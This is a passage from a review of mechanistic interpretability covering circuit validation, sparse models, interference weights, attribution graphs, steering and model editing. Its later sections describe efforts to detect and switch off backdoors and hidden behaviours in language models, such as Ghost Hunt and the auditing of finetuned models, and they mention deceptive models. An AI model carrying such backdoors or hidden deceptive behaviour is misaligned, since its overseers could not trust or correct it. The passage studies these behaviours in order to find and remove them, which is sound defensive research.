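Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether a node carries the information researchers think it does, as well as whether it belongs in the circuit. Researchers state what information each node carries, then replace its activation with one from another input for which that information is the same. If a channel carries only the type of quotation mark, swapping its activation on one double-quoted string for its activation on another should not hurt performance. Nodes outside the circuit receive activations from random inputs. If performance falls,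 the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Scrubbing would reveal the problem with Drori's node for the gender of the first name, because the node's activation at the last word doesn't carry that information in the full model. But scrubbing checks what information passes between nodes, not how each node computes it. Drori thinks scrubbing may be too strict, and almost any explanation short enough to be useful will indeed lose some performance.

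Adversarial ablation doesn't require stating what the nodes mean. Random ablations are no substitute. Bushnaq and colleagues used random ablations to choose a 14-part circuit for "The princess lost", and an adversary broke it as thoroughly as it had broken the six-part one. Circuits pruned without an adversary often gave the chosen word a higher probability than the full model did, which is a warning sign that can be seen even without an adversarial test.

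A third option is to use the circuit to predict what the full model will do on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket circuit. Testing these predictions can also show that a circuit applies to fewer cases than its discoverers thought. Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showing that the GPT-2 name circuit fails on some ordinary inputs.

Each test would probably catch some of the mistakes described above and miss others:

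| Mistake | Causal scrubbing | Adversarial ablation | Prediction on new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out b and c because they cancel | Yes, if their replacements come from different inputs | Yes | Only if they stop cancelling |
| Finding a circuit for the nonsense task | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Finding the wrong pronoun rule | Not with the original sentences | Perhaps not | Yes, with two names of the same gender |
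| A transcoder skipping a step | Yes | Not directly | Only where the outputs differ |

The wrong pronoun rule is hard to catch with the original sentences because the two names always have opposite genders, so any replacement that preserves the second name's gender also preserves the first's. The transcoder's shortcut is hard to catch with an adversary because its features are not parts of the original model that the adversary could restore. Scrubbing can test whether the answer depends on the intermediate results by replacing those results in the original network.

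Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits on shared tasks and models. It scores circuits of several sizes, so researchers can't make a method look good by reporting only its best circuit. It also measures separately how well the circuits perform and how closely they match the model. If a method's circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, their average is 1, but their average distance from 1 is 0.2. The second number would reveal the kind of overshoot that Bushnaq and colleagues saw. Makou and colleagues report that a method based on integrated gradients did best on average. One of the benchmark's models was trained to contain a known circuit, which lets researchers count wrong edges directly, though a method that succeeds there might still fail on a model that learned its circuits through ordinary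 training.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. Researchers transfer the variable's value from one input to another and check whether the output changes as it should. On these tests, SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the same vectors. The tests would detect a node that doesn't represent the variable it is supposed to represent. They might not show which algorithm the model uses, since both of the XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried scored perfectly on a test of this kind.

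## Can small circuits add up to an understanding of a large model?

To understand a whole model, researchers would need enough circuits to cover most of what it does, and would need to know how those circuits work together on ordinary text. Knowing how the model closes strings, counts brackets and picks pronouns is not enough. Researchers could collect circuits one task at a time, or they could explain each part of the model once, for every text in which it matters, and then use those explanations to understand any circuit made of those parts.

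### Adding up circuits from single tasks

Collecting circuits is not straightforward, because a circuit search shows what a part of the model does on the examples of one task, and the part may do something else elsewhere. For example, one of the Texas features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the Dallas question responds to law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal side of this feature hardly matters for that question but could matter a great deal on another prompt. The label "Texas" is accurate but leaves out the legal side.

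Large nodes make the problem worse. Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers contain important components but are not specific to their tasks. If the circuits for two tasks contain mostly the same heads, they show which heads the model relies on in general, but not how it handles the two tasks differently.

Parts shared between tasks can also reduce the work of understanding a large model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude uses the same features for written sums and for very different texts that require addition. They also found that features which work across languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. If larger models generally share more between tasks, the number of separate mechanisms should grow more slowly than the number of things the models can do. But a comparison of two models is weak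 evidence that larger models share more.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim do without tasks. They take a single nonzero weight from an MLP layer and ask when it matters, across the whole range of text on which the model trained. An automated pipeline does the work:

1. It runs the model with and without the weight and measures how much the prediction changes at each token.
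2. It collects the passages that account for 90% of the total change and gives them to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess about when the weight matters, and returns true or false for any token.
3. It scores all the functions and keeps the best one.

The score combines two checks. Let L be the model's normal loss and D the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. The researchers restore the weight only at the tokens the function picks out, which gives a loss of L₁, and then only at all the other tokens, which gives L₂:

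Recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L) / D

Inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L) / D

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.300 to 2.310. If restoring it at the tokens a function picks out lowers the loss to 2.301, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.309, the inverse is 0.1. A function passes with a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. A function that picked out half the tokens at random would score about 0.5 on both and fail. One that picked out every token would get perfect scores without explaining what the weight does, so the researchers reject any function that covers more than half the text.

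For one weight in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the best function only checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". That function has a recovery of 100%, and its inverse has a recovery of 0%.

A function might fit the text from which the language model wrote it and fail on anything else. The researchers therefore tested each one on new text from the same source, first on one sample and then on ten more. In the strictest version, a weight counts only if its average score over the ten samples reliably clears the bar:

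| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model has about twice as many explained weights as the dense one when tested on one new sample, and about six times as many when tested on ten. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that 17% to 35% of weights are explained in sparse models and 5% to 9% in dense ones. Those figures match the results on one new sample, so they are higher for both kinds of model than the results of the strictest test.

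The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. Switching between four language models changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger ones explained more weights, but the four models in the table stayed in the same order. The ranking is therefore better established than any single percentage. Some of the unexplained weights may only need a more capable language model to explain them, while others may need a longer description than the pipeline allows. One weight in the circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the function could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when it could also look back up to eight tokens.

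In a few cases, the small explanations combine into a larger one. A neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the pipeline described its nine incoming weights separately. Some matter for single digits and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and together the descriptions explain how the neuron detects numbers in general. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Six of its incoming weights raise its activation on these verbs, and three others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". But this neuron has 86 incoming weights, and 66 of them had effects too small to measure. Their combined effect is unknown, though each may be negligible alone.

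Most combinations of weights will include at least one without a good explanation. If 15% of weights had good explanations, scattered at random, only 0.3% of paths through three weights would be explained at every step. The real figure is probably higher, because about a quarter of the weights with large effects have good explanations. Removing weights one at a time can also miss those that do the same job, since the model may hardly change when only one of them is removed.

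Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as explained, because they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. This is true but not very informative, because a model with 99% of its weights at zero would count as 99% explained even if nobody understood any of the others. The researchers acknowledge that the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

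### Connections that only get in the way

The obvious way to describe a dense model so that the description holds on every text is to list the connections between its learned features, but many of these connections are accidental because the features share a narrow residual stream. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental connections interference weights and describe them as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one example. Anthropic's researchers had turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

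Turner and colleagues trained a model small enough for them to measure how much of it consists of interference. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, keeping the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, and then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of parameters, because each pair had its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

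The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", which requires an "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model reliably make "utions" less likely.

Turner and colleagues scored connections in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is removed. For a connection that leads straight to an output token, effectiveness is

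½ × average of (sw)² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source, w is the strength of the connection, and p is the probability the model gives to the output token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "IN" adds 2 to the logit of "utions", which still ends up with a probability of 0.0001, and adds 1 to the logit of "E", which ends up with a probability of 0.3. The effectiveness of the first connection is ½ × 4 × 0.0001, or 0.0002. The second connection is half as strong, but its effectiveness is ½ × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.1, which is about 500 times as high.

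Removing the connection to "E" would raise the loss by 0.79 whenever "E" comes next and lower it by 0.21 whenever something else does. If "E" comes next 30% of the time, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.09 on average, so the connection is helpful even though it makes the prediction worse most of the time. Measuring helpfulness therefore requires averaging over a lot of text. The researchers used a billion tokens to estimate it for a sample of 7,765 connections.

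The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The strength of a connection was a poor guide. For example, the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text favoured Chinese characters, as expected, but those of a feature for French word endings led to Arabic script.

The researchers then removed connections, starting with the least effective:

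| Share kept | Connections left | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the 331 million connections are therefore easy to discard. But the 50 million that remain are 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping only 1% of connections seriously damaged its predictions. A better score would not help much, because nearly half of the sampled connections were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate, though, that 2.4% of connections, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the benefit. Their estimate adds up effects measured one at a time, so removing many connections together could do more harm.

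The researchers suspect that the model looks complicated because they described it in the wrong units. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each make 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. Listing those connections takes a million entries, but connecting the tokens through one unit that represents "the word has ended" takes only 2,000, with 1,000 connections in and 1,000 out. If the model contains many patterns like this, a much shorter description may exist, but they haven't found one even for this tiny model.

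### What a readable model costs

Sparse training avoids much of this interference by limiting the connections from the start. But Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, its sparse counterpart would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Better engineering could reduce this. Many neurons die during training, and the optimiser still computes updates for every weight, including the roughly 999 in 1,000 that end up as zero. A larger obstacle is that AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this manage about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A model with nonzero weights scattered at random positions either wastes most of the faster units'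 work on zeros or has to use the slower ones. Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models couldn't match the efficiency of dense ones even on a chip designed for them, because the chip would need extra space for wiring to send each weight to the right place.

Model size is a limit as well as money, since the circuits have stayed readable only in models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. An open model with 27 billion parameters has about a thousand times as many, and it is well short of the largest. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models. They also accept that some behaviour may have no simple description, which is Hendrycks and Hiscott's complexity argument.

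One proposal is to explain only part of a dense model's behavior. Researchers could train a sparse model alongside it on a narrow but important range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take far less computing power, but would leave the dense model's behavior on other text unexplained.

### How many prompts attribution graphs explain

Attribution graphs already work on a commercial model, but they explain only part of what it does. When Anthropic published its main collection of them in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated informally that the graphs had given satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That estimate predates work on attention by Kamath and colleagues, which explains some prompts that the earlier graphs could not.

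A study of rhyming shows why the failures are hard to interpret. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the second line with "habit" instead. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned its rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the planning.

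The graphs also take time to read. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. But each graph covers only one token of the model's output. At an hour and a half each, the graphs for a 500-token answer would take 750 hours to read, or more than four months of full-time work.

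### Larger models use more neurons at a time

The amount there is to read probably also grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues had found that a large model needs only a small share of its neurons on each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In November 2026, inneratom-ai applied the same allowance to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In every family of dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

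| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma models, but the total number of neurons rose 36-fold. Larger models could therefore look simpler by percentage but more complex by neuron count, and the count matters more to anyone who has to follow what the neurons do.

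These figures are tentative because they come from a single forum post that few people seem to have examined. The method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always those with the most effect, so fewer neurons might be enough.

These results are consistent with the much smaller circuits that Arora and colleagues found, in which about 200 neurons accounted for whether a verb is singular or plural. Those circuits explain one choice between two forms, while the larger counts cover everything that affects the model's prediction, such as the topic, the style and which words are possible at all. A person who understood the 200 neurons would know why the model wrote "are" instead of "is", but not why it used a form of "to be" there.

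Researchers need to describe each neuron only once, however many tokens it affects, so descriptions alone are manageable. Interactions between neurons are harder. The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons on a single token, which form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs will hardly matter, but researchers would still have to identify the ones that do.

### Having AI read the circuits

The main reply is that people no longer have to interpret the circuits themselves. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and a language model wrote the functions for single weights. Gao and colleagues think the main obstacle to automated interpretation is a lack of good units to describe, and that sparse circuits could supply them. If they are right, the hours a person needs for each graph are not a fundamental limit.

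But reading the units faster doesn't make them any better. An agent that examined the connection from "IN" to "utions" could probably invent a plausible reason for it. The study of single weights shows how often this might happen. About 12% of the weights in Pythia-70M seemed to have an explanation when tested on the same text the language model had used to write the explanations, but only 0.4% did after the strictest test. How far we can trust automated explanations therefore depends on how well they are tested, especially in dense models.

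Automation also can't recover what the transcoder failed to capture. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a pipeline that groups the features in attribution graphs with little human help. On two circuits for questions about capitals, its groups had an average completeness score of 0.83 but a replacement score of only 0.53. The second score means the groups traced about half of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

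Even if an agent correctly explained each of the 50 million connections left in the one-layer model in ten words, the explanations would total 500 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 16 years of full-time work to read them, and this model is far too small to be useful. In practice, people would read a summary, and another AI system would probably choose what to include.

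A reliable set of explanations for a large model could be useful even if no one could read all of it. An engineer doesn't read every line of a large program, but can look up the part that matters and test it. Someone could likewise ask why the model gave a certain answer, see which parts were involved, and change those parts to check the explanation. They would understand that one answer, but the account of the whole model would exist only in a database.

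Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project", because its methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them. People already trust some very long computer-checked proofs that nobody can follow in full, but a proof checker verifies every step, while tests for circuits only sample the model's behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, tested their functions only on text like the training data. testingthewaters proposed a test that compares an explanation with simply reading the prompt. For automated explanations, the most useful version would use people and unusual prompts, to see whether the explanations had taught them anything about the model.

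## Does knowing the circuit let people change behaviour predictably?

Someone who understands how a model produces a behaviour should be able to change it and know in advance what else will change. A successful change proves little on its own, though, because people can alter a model's behaviour without understanding it. They can reword the prompt, finetune the model (train it further on examples), or steer it with an average-difference vector, which needs only two sets of prompts:

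v = (average activation on prompts with a trait) − (average activation on prompts without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's normal activation, h′ is the activation that replaces it, and α sets the strength of the push.

An intervention chosen from a circuit should do better than these simple methods, and much better than random changes of the same size. Researchers need the random comparison because a large enough change in almost any direction will stop a model from answering correctly. They also need to check how much the intervention affects the model's other behaviour, and whether it works on inputs they didn't use to design it.

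An edit's side effects are easy to underestimate when the behaviour it targets is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs at one token in 1,000, and an edit fixes it every time but also changes the model's prediction at 2% of the other tokens. The edit then makes about 20 unwanted changes for every wanted one.

The swap in Claude changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and the single neuron in Llama switched it between naming capitals and naming states. Both interventions had the specific effects that researchers would expect from the circuits. But anyone can get "Sacramento" by typing "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" in the prompt, so these experiments are better evidence that the explanations are correct than that they are useful in practice.

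### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Sparse models are readable but need too much compute for everyday use, so Gao and colleagues tried to apply what they learned from one to an ordinary dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

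Besides ordinary next-token prediction, the training has three aims:

1. Each bridge should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the other way round.
2. If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the output should match the dense model's.
3. The output should also match if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

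A four-layer model has four attention and four MLP sublayers, and each could come from either of the two models, which gives 256 mixtures. The researchers would ideally train on all of them, but they use only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

To steer the dense model, they first find the sparse model's circuit for a task and choose one node by hand. The node has to matter when they ablate it and has to stand for something recognisable. They then run the sparse model on two versions of a prompt and translate the difference in that node into a change in the dense model:

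change in h = s × (c′ − c) × r

Here c is the node's activation on the prompt they want to alter, c′ is its activation on the opposite version of that prompt, r is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the node, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. If the node's activation is 2 in a double-quoted string and −2 in a single-quoted one, the change at half strength is 0.5 × (−2 − 2) × r, or −2r.

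The first test used the quotation mark task. The sparse model's circuit resembled the one for closing strings described earlier, with a channel that classifies the type of quote. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and shifted its activations along the translated direction. The probability that it would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second test, the model should write a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Giving this channel its `while True` value on a prompt ending in `return True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was less steep. Gao and colleagues think they only partly changed the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

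These results are encouraging because a person chose each node by reading a circuit in one model, and it had the expected effect in another. But Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers two simple tasks in a four-layer model. The obvious alternative is an average-difference vector computed directly from the dense model, which doesn't require a sparse model. For quotation marks, the prompts can be identical except for the quote, so that vector would probably isolate the difference too. A bridge might have more of an advantage with something like deception, where honest and deceptive prompts differ in many ways and an average-difference vector would combine all those differences.

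### Deleting what a classifier should ignore

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. They trained the classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the labels would show that this was a mistake.

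Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of SAE features that accounts for the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that are not.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data without those features.

The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women when the biography was about a woman. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If gender plays no part, the predictions should match gender only half the time.

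Before ablation, the classifier identified the profession correctly in about 62% of cases, and its answers matched gender in 87%. Ablating the 55 features raised accuracy on profession to 88% and lowered the match with gender to 54%. Retraining then raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

SHIFT does well on several parts of the test. It worked on kinds of people absent from the training data, and it improved performance on the intended task. Even without retraining, ablating the person's choice of features worked as well as ablating the 55 features that a search using gender labels had found most responsible for the bias. SHIFT used no gender labels, whereas an average-difference vector for gender would need examples sorted by gender.

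The researchers also tried using neurons, but could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Ablating 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set also worked less well than SHIFT. The comparison with neurons may not be reliable, because Arora and colleagues later found that neurons look much better when taken before the down projection and scored with RelP.

SHIFT depends on a person recognising which features are irrelevant, and gender is an easy case. If a hospital's classifier relied on a subtle trace of which scanner took each image, someone reading the feature descriptions might not notice. SHIFT also needs only a list of the features that affect the output, not the connections between them, so its success is stronger evidence that readable features are useful than that tracing the connections is.

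### Rewriting one piece of the weights

Splitting the weights into simple subcomponents should make it possible to edit a model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues first checked that ablating chosen subcomponents had specific effects. In a circuit for closing an angle bracket, two MLP subcomponents contributed most to the answer `>`. Ablating one lowered the probability of this answer from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The lost probability went to other closing symbols such as `)`, so the two subcomponents seem to affect which bracket the model closes rather than whether it closes one.

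The researchers then tried to edit the model by hand so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, `:o`. A simple rule about colons would not work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon. In one MLP layer, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, and they edited one of them.

On an input x, a subcomponent contributes (v · x)u. The researchers left v, the direction it reads, alone and replaced u with the direction that makes the model write "o":

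new contribution = −α (v · x) ô

Here ô is that direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because v · x is negative when this subcomponent is active. If v · x is −2 and α is 3, the layer adds 6 times ô. On text where v · x is near zero, it adds almost nothing.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. One version of LoRA trained on 10 examples and another on 947. Both learned to write "o" while changing other predictions as little as possible. The researchers measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately across ordinary text:

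| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across all text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The hand edit beat finetuning only when training examples were scarce, and only across ordinary text. This is still a respectable result for the first editing method the researchers tried. Another layer lies between the edited weights and the output, and the researchers suspect that an edit direction that disturbs this layer less would have fewer side effects.

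LoRA had help from the decomposition, because its training examples were places where the chosen subcomponent mattered, so the emoticons had already been found. The scoring favoured the edit, because the researchers measured success only at tokens where that subcomponent was active. Five other subcomponents also respond to emoticons, so the score doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed. The researchers also say they picked an easy example, in which a few subcomponents were devoted almost entirely to one job.

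An edit of this kind doesn't require a decomposition. In a widely read example from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, by writing a program that changed some of its weights without training. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit amounts to steering. It pushes the model's activations along a fixed direction d, with a strength that depends on the activations themselves:

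y′ = y + (s · y)d

Bushnaq and colleagues' edit has nearly the same form, with v as the sensing vector, which determines when to push. Astra's prompt mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops. Astra confirmed this from the model's answers, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and built a direction from them without tracing a circuit. ZhiW then improved the edit by training the sensing vector. A circuit could in principle supply a better direction or sensing vector, but this simple method was enough to produce a useful change.

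### Choosing neurons by what they write

A neuron is also already a kind of steering vector, since it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in an amount that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap tested whether people could use such vectors without training anything. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and J-lens readings of their outputs.

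When used as steering vectors, the chosen neurons changed behaviour about as well as trained methods. When used to detect harmful text, they generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a good result for neurons because, unlike the trained methods, they require neither examples of the behaviour nor a dictionary of features, which takes a lot of compute to build.

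Using neurons only matched the trained method, so it is most useful to people who don't have labelled examples. The experiment also tests single readable units more than circuits. A person can choose a neuron because it makes the model write "John" without knowing what activates that neuron or which later neurons respond to it.

In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov makes the broader claim that interventions on neurons can remove sensitive information and harmful behaviour from language models with surgical precision. Belinkov also argues that researchers need to automate such methods before applying them beyond simple tasks.

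### Prompting and finetuning as rivals

Learned features performed poorly in the best-known comparison of steering methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AxBench*, to test how well different methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. They tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and took the concepts from descriptions of SAE features. They steered the model with each method while it answered ordinary requests, and a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent.

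The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Under this formula, a 0 on any one grade makes the overall score 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An intervention that forces the concept into every sentence but ruins the answer therefore scores 0.

Asking the model to mention a concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Both did far better than SAE steering, which adds the feature that supposedly represents the concept. Even average-difference vectors did better than SAE features. The result deserves weight partly because the concepts came from the SAE's own labels, so every concept had a matching feature.

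The labels may also have hurt the SAEs' results, because they came mostly from the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* by scoring each feature separately for how well it describes the input and how clearly it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. When they discarded features with little clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

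This reply convincingly attributes the poor scores in part to the choice of features. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows the same gap between input and output, since its description didn't mention the name it writes. But discarding weak features also limits which concepts the method can steer towards. If the only feature for a concept has no clear effect on the output, better selection won't help.

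Steering can also have side effects. *mind the coherence gap* tested an automatic tool from Goodfire that steers with several features at once, and found that it had trouble keeping the text coherent. A test that checked only whether the target concept appeared would have missed this.

Prompting also has limits that *AxBench* did not test. It depends on the model following the prompt, and a model with a hidden behaviour may not. A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt to remove a tendency to deceive. The results are stronger evidence against SAEs as a general steering tool than against the hope that internal methods will help where prompts fail.

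### The same direction at another strength

Most feature methods assume, roughly, that a direction always stands for one concept and that a longer push along it means more of that concept. Steering would be easier to predict if this were true, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that the assumption can fail badly in ordinary language models.

Hewitt trained a single vector v to steer a model towards four different tasks, one of which was to write with negative sentiment. The tasks differed only in the strength of the push:

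| Added to the activations | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| α₁v | Task 1 only |
| α₂v | Task 2 only |
| α₃v | Task 3 only |
| α₄v | Task 4 only |

A researcher who tried only the first strength might conclude that v stands for negative sentiment and expect a greater strength to make the text gloomier, but the model would start doing something else. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. So a researcher who tests two interventions separately may not be able to predict their combined effect.

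Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so one objection is that a feature or an average difference might have more predictable effects. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural direction and that vectors found by training usually steer better than average differences, but accepts that some directions may behave in the simple way. The experiments show what a model can do with a direction, but not how often changing an SAE feature or a neuron would have similarly unexpected effects.

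Even so, the result is relevant to much of the evidence from circuits. The Dallas experiments, for example, pushed activations well beyond their usual values, where the effect of a smaller change may not predict the effect of a larger one. Researchers can partly address this by testing several strengths and combinations of changes, and by reporting the ones that failed.

### When nobody knows what triggers the behaviour

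Average-difference vectors need examples of the behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that such examples may be unavailable in some of the cases that matter most. If a model is deceptive, people may not know any input that reveals it, so they can't collect the two sets of prompts. SAE features avoid this problem in principle, but a given SAE may not contain the right feature, and SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features.

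One test is whether researchers can switch off a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took a direction from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect backdoored models, and pushed the activations along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across any one family of models without breaking the models.

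A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a clear paragraph.

These experiments used simple directions, not circuits, so they aren't evidence against circuit methods. They show why a comparison with random directions is useful. Pushing along a direction that detects a problem may have no more effect than pushing along a random one, even if a few successful examples make it look effective.

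Comparing neurons before and after finetuning seems more promising for this kind of search. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and some had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They compared every neuron in each finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. The comparison also helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours from the weights.

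This makes control easier indirectly. Once an auditor has identified a model's hidden behaviour, a developer can collect examples of it and remove it with finetuning or another standard method, without having to intervene on the circuit. But the comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have, and it would not reveal a behaviour that was already present in that model.

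### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

The doubt about whether understanding helps with editing goes back to work on facts. Researchers had used a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They add noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model no longer answers "Seattle", and then restore the original activations at one layer at a time:

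tracing effect = p(Seattle, one layer restored) − p(Seattle, noise only)

If the probability is 0.05 with the noise and 0.45 after restoring a layer, the tracing effect at that layer is 0.40. High values in the middle MLP layers suggested that these layers store facts, and that people should therefore edit the facts there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the second step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts, they edited different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. For the usual task of replacing one fact with another, the tracing effect did not show which layer to edit. In one variant of the task, the two were somewhat related, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better. They concluded that a better understanding of how a model works may not always help people change it.

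An edit can work at a layer other than the one where the model stored the fact. Information about the Space Needle, for example, passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit can override it at several of them. An editing method may also work better at some layers for reasons unrelated to where the fact is stored.

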